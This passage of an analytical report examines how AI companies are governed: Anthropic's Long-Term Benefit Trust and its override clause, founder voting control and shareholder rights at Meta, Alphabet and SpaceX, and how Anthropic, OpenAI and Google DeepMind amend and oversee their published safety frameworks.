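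The Trust is also one member short. Its four trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

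Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go straight into a senior job at the company, though it does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. Anyone hoping for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the company's executives, and a waiting period would reduce that incentive.

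Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some major actions. Under the pre-listing charter, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. An earlier version of the charter required five days' notice of such a share transfer, which is very little time to find new directors. Closing a product would probably not trigger the right.

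Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, both hold seats that the Trust fills. But Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board makes the final decision on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. On paper, then, the body that oversees OpenAI has a clearer power to stop a release than Anthropic's does.

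The trustees can also advise executives and speak publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. Criticism in this commentary could embarrass the company and warn investors that a change of directors might follow.

### The case against guardians whom investors cannot remove

Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a guardian of a company's mission can do more harm than good. They start from a conflict built into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies take money from investors who want profit, but people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission.

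The next premise is that guardians lack the usual constraints. Investors generally cannot dismiss them, and no bonus scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that well enough. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".

From this, Fried and Reiter infer that guardians can fail in two directions. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, since the company depends on investors, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, in a way that both hurts investors and sets back the mission. They call this "double trouble".

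The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years.

In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

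Fried and Reiter also cite OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which directors put investors' money at risk by dismissing Altman and then mostly lost their own seats. Many of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left, some to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that backing a company whose guardians cannot be removed by investors is a serious risk for those investors, and predict that few companies will deliberately adopt such a structure.

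The argument shows that double trouble is possible, but not how likely it is. Only three companies fit the paper's definition, and Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public breakdown. Unilever could also defeat the directors because it controlled operations, so the case may equally show the danger of giving a guardian too little power. OpenAI is an even weaker example, because the dispute was not clearly about the mission and its investors recovered. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

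Fried and Reiter also argue that even a wise guardian may do the public little good. If one company gives up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without a guardian can take the business, while the first company's investors still lose the profits.

### Whether anyone can still remove Anthropic's trustees

In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to agree to most changes to the Trust, but a "failsafe" let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained board seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the clause as a protection for shareholders.

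Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic had avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. It limits how much harm the trustees can do to investors, but Fried and Reiter accept that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

That concession is the core of the objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Trustees matter most when the mission requires an expensive sacrifice, which is also when shareholders have the most reason to remove them. Trustees who know this may avoid confronting shareholders.

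The seriousness of the objection depends on the size of the required majority and who holds the votes. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated summary of the pre-listing charter, describes two ways to amend the charter's provisions on the Trust. One involved 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other required 85% of all voting power. An 85% threshold gives a guardian considerable protection, because holders of just over 15% of the votes can block its removal.

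loops found no override in the charter itself that would work without the trustees' consent, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic filed that agreement with its S-1, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Some form of override therefore survived the listing, but the old percentages may not have.

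The people who can use the override appear to have changed. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter could still describe the override as a tool for investors. Since the listing, all Class A shares together have carried at most 49.9% of general votes. If the founder share counts in a vote to remove the Trust, investors cannot reach any supermajority without the founders.

This weakens both sides' accounts of the clause. Outside investors cannot use the clause alone, so it no longer gives them the protection that Fried and Reiter recommend. It also leaves the Trust exposed to the founders. Two of them are Anthropic's chief executive and president, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

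If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would still need the employees' approval. Rijo reports that employees vote through Class E shares, which they lose if they join a rival. Their approval is a real check if they care about the mission. But many also own stock that would gain value from faster growth, and in 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

### Who can take a PBC to court

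If a guardian fails to act, shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

At OpenAI, the Foundation and Microsoft easily qualify to sue under section 367, but a very large number of small investors would have to combine their holdings to do so. At Anthropic, any large fund can afford the required $2 million of shares. The Trust probably cannot sue, because its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the total and has no financial rights.

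Such suits are rare even where shareholders meet the threshold, mainly because shareholders have little to gain. A shareholder who forced Anthropic to delay a lucrative model for the public's benefit would pay legal fees and reduce the value of their own shares. The legal standard also favours directors, as the MPower ruling showed. A plaintiff would need evidence of how the directors weighed the competing interests, and most of that evidence is in private board papers.

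OpenAI's purpose has better-placed defenders than Anthropic's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court over the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring, and they lose no money if the company puts its mission ahead of profit. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so neither attorney general has that role with Anthropic.

It is also up to insiders to enforce the Trust's own duties. The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people, so it has no beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected that aim. The company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to a passage from the Trust's legal designers in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

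If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, the stake a shareholder needs to sue its directors will fall from billions of dollars to $2 million. Many more shareholders will then be able to sue, but they will have to meet the same demanding standard to win.

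## Founder voting control and the rights of ordinary shareholders

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX choose the directors because their shares carry more votes than the ones most investors can buy. Anthropic's founder share has a similar effect, but only on the board seats that its trust does not fill. The other three companies have no trust or foundation above their boards.

### How extra votes add up to control

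A dual-class company sells shares with one vote each, usually called Class A, to the public. Its founders and other early holders keep Class B shares, which often carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, and these are the only ten-vote shares, the founder has 10*s*/(1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This exceeds one half when *s* is greater than 1/11, so a founder with about 9.1% of the shares can win any ordinary vote.

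Alphabet's founders need an even smaller stake to keep control, because 45% of the company's shares are in a third class with no votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) notes that employees receive their stock in this class, so paying them in shares does not weaken the founders' control.

| Company | Founder | Share of votes | Share of all stock | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | April 2026 |
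| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% (27.4% and 25.3%) | 11.2% of Class A and B shares; non-voting shares not counted | April 2026 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 83.8% | 42.5% | Expected after the mid-2026 listing |

The Meta and Alphabet figures are taken or derived from the companies' 2026 proxy statements. Alphabet's statement does not list the founders' non-voting shares, so they may own more or less than 11.2% of the company's total stock. Musk's percentages come from To Vima's *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control*, which bases them on SpaceX's registration statement.

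SpaceX also lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board on their own, so Musk could still choose most of the directors if he held less than half of the total vote. Sen, Kerber and McGee report that Class B shares become ordinary shares when their owner sells them, which leaves the remaining Class B holders with a larger part of the vote. Only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive new Class B shares.

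### What "controlled company" status switches off

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, and to leave executive pay and the choice of board candidates to independent directors. A controlled company can claim an exemption from these rules, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

Meta qualifies for the exemptions but has chosen not to use them. Eleven of the twelve directors it nominated in 2026 are independent under Nasdaq's definition, and only independent directors sit on its committees. SpaceX said it would rely on exemptions. Public pension officials objected in a letter quoted by Fortune that this adds to Musk's "insulation of accountability".

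Independent directors can ask harder questions than a founder's employees can, but at a controlled company they keep their seats only while the founder votes for them. Nasdaq's definition of independence also allows fairly close ties to the company. Six of Meta's independent directors hold senior posts at companies that buy advertising from it. The board considered these ties and judged them harmless. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and now helps lead Meta Compute, the team responsible for the company's computing capacity.

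### Meta closes its models and spends more

For years Meta published the weights of its main AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone could download and adapt them. Zuckerberg argued publicly for this policy in July 2024. But when Meta released the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs in April 2026, it did not publish the weights. This reversal passes the contradiction test because outside developers had built products expecting Meta's models to be open.

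Meta's spending rose at the same time. In January 2026 it told investors to expect capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, compared with about $72 billion in 2025. Its total costs in the first quarter were $33.4 billion, 35% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 33%.

Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, told shareholders that the board had overseen the company's AI strategy, including its frontier models, its infrastructure and the deals that pay for it. In June 2025 the board created a risk and strategy committee to review new initiatives and make recommendations. The committee met twice that year, and its listed duties do not include the power to approve or block projects.

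Meta's shareholders met on 27 May 2026, after the model's release. The board asked them to elect directors and confirm the auditor, but not to approve the closed model or the spending. According to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026), Zuckerberg used the meeting to describe opportunities in advertising, AI agents for people and businesses, and AI hardware. Shareholders who disliked the plan could sell their shares or vote against the directors, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to re-elect them.

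### SpaceX buys xAI and rents chips to its rival

Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Such a deal creates a conflict of interest over the price. If a founder owns 40% of the buyer and 60% of the target, every dollar the buyer overpays in cash costs the founder 40 cents and brings in 60 cents, while the buyer's other shareholders lose money. A committee of directors without ties to the founder, or a vote of the other shareholders, can protect those shareholders.

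SpaceX was still private, so it did not have to tell the public at the time whether it had used either safeguard. People who bought shares in the summer had no vote on the acquisition, but they could read about it in the registration statement before deciding whether to invest. The accounts in that document include xAI's earlier results as if the companies had already been combined, which is the normal treatment for companies under common control.

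New investors also had no vote on the contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, although the May filing disclosed it and it is large enough to pass the share test. The contract may help a competitor of xAI, SpaceX's own AI laboratory, but the merger removed a conflict because the same shareholders now receive the rent and bear any harm to xAI.

Musk's other businesses still create conflicts of interest. He runs the carmaker Tesla, and Sen and colleagues note that his power over mergers could make it easier to combine the two companies. Dividing scarce chips or engineers between them could also favour one company's shareholders over the other's.

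### Alphabet drops its weapons pledge

In 2018, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 and announced the revised principles in a blog post. The change took little effort and Google could reverse it in a day, but it contradicted a public commitment that employees and customers had relied on.

No law required Google to ask Alphabet's directors or shareholders first. Alphabet held its annual meeting four months later, on 6 June 2025. If shareholders had voted then on restoring the pledge, Page and Brin together could have defeated it.

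Shareholders who wanted closer supervision of AI said that in October 2025 Alphabet also removed civil and human rights from the written duties of its board committees. Alphabet replied in 2026 that the whole board oversees AI, including its human rights risks, and that directors regularly discuss AI strategy. In the same reply, the board cited the AI principles as a guide to the company's work but did not mention that Alphabet had dropped the weapons pledge.

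The reply gives some reason to believe that directors discuss AI, but investors cannot tell from it whether directors discussed this change before Google made it. None of the fourteen items on the 2026 ballot dealt directly with the pledge. The closest, a request for a report on privacy risks, including government surveillance and targeting, received 6% of the vote.

### What the votes look like without the founders

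Shareholders at listed companies can put proposals on the ballot if they meet certain conditions. Most of these proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore one that passes. Founders' votes make the official results a poor measure of what other investors want, but readers can estimate other investors' support from the published figures.

In June 2026, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for AI oversight. The proposal received 461 million of 12,370 million votes, or 3.7%. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board. That removes 8,358 million votes:

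461 / (12,370 − 8,358) = 461 / 4,012 ≈ 11.5%

Some Class B holders are neither directors nor executives. Excluding only the directors' and executives' 7,706 million votes puts support at 9.9%. The proposal failed badly by either method.

The calculation for Meta is rougher. Out of every 100 possible votes, about 92 were present at the meeting and Zuckerberg held 60.8, leaving 31.2 for everyone else. A proposal for a report on the data Meta uses in AI received 10.2% support, or about 9.4 of the 92 votes. If Zuckerberg voted against it, about 30% of the other votes were in favour. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because some shares that brokers hold for clients count as present but not as votes on such proposals.

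| Company and proposal, 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without founders' extra-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% (461 million votes) | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% (1,146 million) | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data use | 12.2% (1,511 million) | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% (3,847 million) | 95.9% |
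| Meta: report on AI data use | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | About 78% |

The founders' votes decided the proposals for equal voting. At Alphabet, outside support was about 82% even by the more cautious method, which excludes only directors' and executives' votes. Equal voting received almost the same number of votes in 2025, according to Equibles, so this support was not a sudden protest.

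The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal's sponsor identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. They may also worry that audit committees already have too much to do.

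At Amazon, where all shares have equal votes, a proposal about the effect of data centres on climate targets won 18.4% of the vote. Similar proposals won about 7% at Alphabet and Meta, but excluding the founders' votes, support was an estimated 23% at Alphabet and 20% at Meta. Outside investors therefore seem to hold similar views at all three companies.

A shareholder proposal described in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asked Meta to publish separate voting results for each class of shares from 2027. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged other shareholders to support it. Meta's board called the disclosure unnecessary, and the proposal failed. The board's objection is hard to justify, because disclosure would cost little and would not reduce Zuckerberg's power. Exact figures would also make it harder for directors to dismiss opposition.

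Shareholders may find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. In the 2026 season, the SEC stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon sought to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none reached a vote. Texas allows listed companies based there to accept proposals only from investors with at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes. To Vima lists stricter proposal rules among SpaceX's protections for insiders.

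### The argument over founder control

Supporters of founder control argue that valuable technology can take many years to pay off, and that investors who plan to sell sooner may press a company to cut research or raise its immediate profits. A founder with a majority of the votes can resist that pressure and can change the company's direction quickly without winning over large funds. Alphabet's board, for example, credits the company's share structure with protecting its "pioneering work in AI" from short-term pressure.

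The premise about long projects is sound, but AI spending in 2026 is weak evidence for the rest of the case for founder control. Amazon, whose shares carry equal votes, also spends heavily on AI, and private investors have financed years of losses at OpenAI. Short-term pressure threatens unpopular projects more. Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its 2025 costs, on Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Shareholders with equal votes might have forced Meta to spend less on it.

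Critics can cite the same division, because nobody outside Meta can make Zuckerberg stop if the headsets never pay off. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, made a related objection to SpaceX's structure, warning that buyers of ordinary shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew.

Investors cannot tell whether a founder is being patient or stubborn until the results arrive, so the case for founder control depends on the founder's judgement staying good for decades, including in fields the founder did not know when the company listed. That case is stronger for a young company still building the founder's original idea than for Alphabet, which listed in 2004. It also does not address conflicts of interest, because a founder can be patient without deciding both sides of a deal.

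### What the evidence says about dual-class shares

Dual-class listings have become common. According to finance professor Jay Ritter's data, reported by Lichtenberg, they made up 41% of US listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had more than one class of shares.

Ritter also compared technology companies that had listed since 1980. Over their first three years, those with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This difference does not show that extra votes caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power and can more easily persuade investors to accept weak voting rights.

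Three years is also too short to test the main objection, that a founder's control costs other shareholders more as the company ages. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented a longer-term study of 157 dual-class listings. Some had a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed period. Seven or more years after listing, companies without such a clause traded at a significant discount to companies with one. This comparison does not prove cause either, because founders who accept a time limit may differ in other ways.

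Together, the findings fit the view that founder control does little harm early on and becomes riskier later. A sunset clause suits that pattern. The sponsors of the equal-voting proposal at Alphabet suggested a phase-out within seven years, the period that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends. A founder who wanted to keep control after that would have to persuade shareholders to vote for an extension.

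### How the choice of state affects the right to sue

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may still be able to sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors, officers or a controlling shareholder on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware sets no minimum stake for such suits at an ordinary corporation.

Delaware's 2025 amendments made suits over a founder's deals harder to win. They shielded most independently approved deals from challenge and narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. A person now qualifies only by holding a majority of the votes, having the right to choose a majority of the board, or holding at least one-third of the votes along with real power over management. Zuckerberg meets the definition easily. Page and Brin each fall below one-third, so a court would treat them as controllers only if they had agreed to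 act together.

Texas gives SpaceX's directors much more protection. State law lets a company block derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares, and SpaceX has adopted that limit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $30 billion. Texas law also protects directors and officers from liability unless the plaintiff shows fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Boeing's shareholders were able to sue over directors' failure to monitor aircraft safety, but a similar case against SpaceX's directors would face both barriers.

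A controlling founder strongly influences which of these systems applies. Moving a company to another state generally requires approval from the board and a majority of the votes, so a founder with both can choose the law that governs suits against the founder.

SpaceX has also restricted how investors can sue it for misleading them. Investors usually bring these claims as class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone who suffered the same loss. In 2025, the SEC dropped its long-standing resistance to mandatory arbitration clauses. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026), SpaceX then adopted rules that send claims to a chosen court or, under certain conditions, to private arbitrators. The rules also bar jury trials and class actions, and stop investors from combining similar claims.

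Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) finds that SpaceX's arbitration rules reproduce most features of federal securities litigation but not the class action. The lack of class actions matters most to small investors. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) set a maximum price of $162 a share for European buyers. An investor who bought 100 shares at that price and lost 20% because of a misleading statement would have lost $3,240, far less than the likely cost of lawyers and expert witnesses.

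Without class actions, small investors are left with claims that cost more to bring than they could recover. Large funds can still afford to bring their own cases, and the company's rules do not bind the SEC, so it can also sue. Companies argue that class actions often produce large fees for lawyers and small payments for investors, and that current shareholders bear the cost. Those are good reasons to reform class actions, but they do not justify taking them away from small investors.

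Before SpaceX listed, pension officials from New York and California criticised its arbitration rules, permanent extra votes, limits on removing Musk and barriers to derivative suits in a letter dated 13 May, according to The Texas Lawbook. Each feature removes a remedy that might have made up for the loss of another. Since 2025, Delaware's code has guaranteed shareholders access to at least one court in the state for such claims, so Meta and Alphabet could not easily copy the whole arrangement while they remain incorporated there.

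## Changing a published safety commitment

A safety framework covers much more than Google's weapons pledge, which was a short promise about one use of AI. The framework sets out which AI capabilities a company considers dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

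A framework is part of a company's strategy because it limits which models the company may release, and when. Following it also takes staff and money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimated that meeting one of its security levels would take roughly 5% to 10% of employees. Delays are also expensive. At the rate Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the year after September 2026, about $17.7 billion would come due during a three-month delay to a model.

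### Promises, policies and legal duties

How firmly a safety rule binds a company depends on its form:

- A promise is a statement that the company will or will not do something. Breaking it costs trust, but outsiders can usually sue only if the promise is part of a contract or misled investors.
- A policy is a set of rules that the company applies to itself and can amend. Anyone who relies on it also relies on the people who can change it.
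- A legal duty comes from a legislature or regulator. The company cannot amend it, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "public commitment", but the same document explained how the board could change it. The company had already changed it several times. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2025, the month it first activated stricter protections for its models, the company narrowed the list of people those protections had to stop from stealing a model.

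### What Anthropic had said about pausing

Version 2.2 matched safeguards to a model's capabilities. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed "ASL-3" protections, which guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold like this, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

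If the protections were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that were just as protective. If no such measures worked, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or delete its weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

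By 2026, this rule mattered mainly for future models. Anthropic had put ASL-3 protections in place but had left the safeguards for higher levels largely undefined.

A footnote contained an exception under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

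### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and even one is careless, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest.

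In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also promised to keep a public list of safety goals and report on its progress, though it does not treat the goals as "hard commitments".

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

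| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training of equally or more capable models until security is adequate | Anthropic promises a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Anthropic must have them before it trains or releases such a model | Anthropic recommends them to the industry and sets goals for itself |
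| Public evidence | Summaries of safety reports when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis of some new models |
| Full reports inside the company | A subset of staff sees minimally redacted versions | At least 200 employees see unredacted versions |
| The trustees | They receive reports, and the board consults them on amendments | They can also request an outside review, and must approve the reviewers and some reports |

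Some later amendments changed definitions. The promises to delay and the main requirement for outside review apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

By July, there were two ways to meet the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress steady.

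Anthropic explained these changes, and the threshold is hard to define. But a board should examine a new definition as carefully as a new rule, because redefining a threshold can delay a safeguard without changing the safeguard itself.

### Who approved the rewrite

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0 kept this procedure. In its announcement, Anthropic explains its reasons at length but does not mention the board's vote or the trustees' advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether any director or trustee objected.

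When the trustees are consulted on a change, they can argue against it but cannot block it. The rewrite did give them a veto in one case. Both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a risky model.

This veto has two weaknesses. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and so would probably decide whether the argument had played a major role. The board could also remove the veto through another amendment, for which it would only have to consult the trustees. The trustees' strongest power is still the right to replace the directors they appoint.

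In April, Anthropic promised the trustees regular briefings and let them request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These rights help trustees with no technical background, who no longer have to rely on executives' assessments alone.

### The arguments for and against the rewrite

Anthropic bases its case for the rewrite on the claim that the danger to society depends on the actions of all AI developers together. It argues that if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

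The announcement also describes two practical problems. First, tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the risk unclear. Second, a company acting alone may be unable to reach the highest levels of security. A report by the research organisation RAND described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

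Defenders also point out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The employee who led the rewrite made this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee also conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Critics reply that the policy's own text created the impression. The first version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling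 Policy v3* argued that if the pause had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so directly.

The footnote in version 2.2 only partly supports the defenders. It made the safeguards depend on competitors, but only if a competitor created a serious risk. Anthropic removed the general rule before it needed this exception. It did not say that a competitor had created such a risk, and it wrote that one company pausing while others raced ahead was a situation that "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely.

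Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, so rewriting the policy did not violate it. But the rewrite contradicted what many people reasonably understood the company to have promised, so it counts as a change of strategy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

The argument about competition is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to turn internal requirements into goals. Anthropic says the old policy worked as a "forcing function", with staff developing better filters for dangerous content because the rules required them. Public goals may have a similar effect, but a manager under pressure can more easily miss a goal than skip a condition for release.

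### Who can change or override the rules elsewhere

OpenAI's executives make the final decisions under its framework, including whether to accept any remaining risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a provision that lets them decide without the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

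Google DeepMind's safety framework has become less specific. An earlier version named three internal councils that oversaw safety decisions. The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

| Company | Who may amend the framework | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | Who may override that decision |
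|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust has a veto only if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Probably executives, subject to the board | Executives | The Safety and Security Committee and the board |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates | An unnamed "governance function" | The framework names nobody |

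The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release rests on OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI cannot remove that power by rewriting its framework. If executives loosened the company's thresholds, the committee could still halt a release. At Anthropic, the trustees' veto exists only in a policy that the board can amend.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results.

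The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each area counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within it have different weights. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, which average to about 34%, the highest overall score. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot by adopting one another's commitments.

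The study found board-level oversight of risk at only three companies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on this criterion, and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less.

| Company | Overall score | Risk governance | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
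| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |

The count of three is generous, because Anthropic earned its 25% for having its board approve policy changes and receive safety reports, and its framework described no risk committee. Anthropic scored 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, its Trust. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion.

The scores measure published text, and a company's practice can be stronger or weaker than its text. Meta's board already had its risk and strategy committee, but the study gave credit only for what a framework described. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual safety document. OpenAI's 90% reflects its committee's strong written powers and doesn't show whether the committee has ever used them to stop a release.

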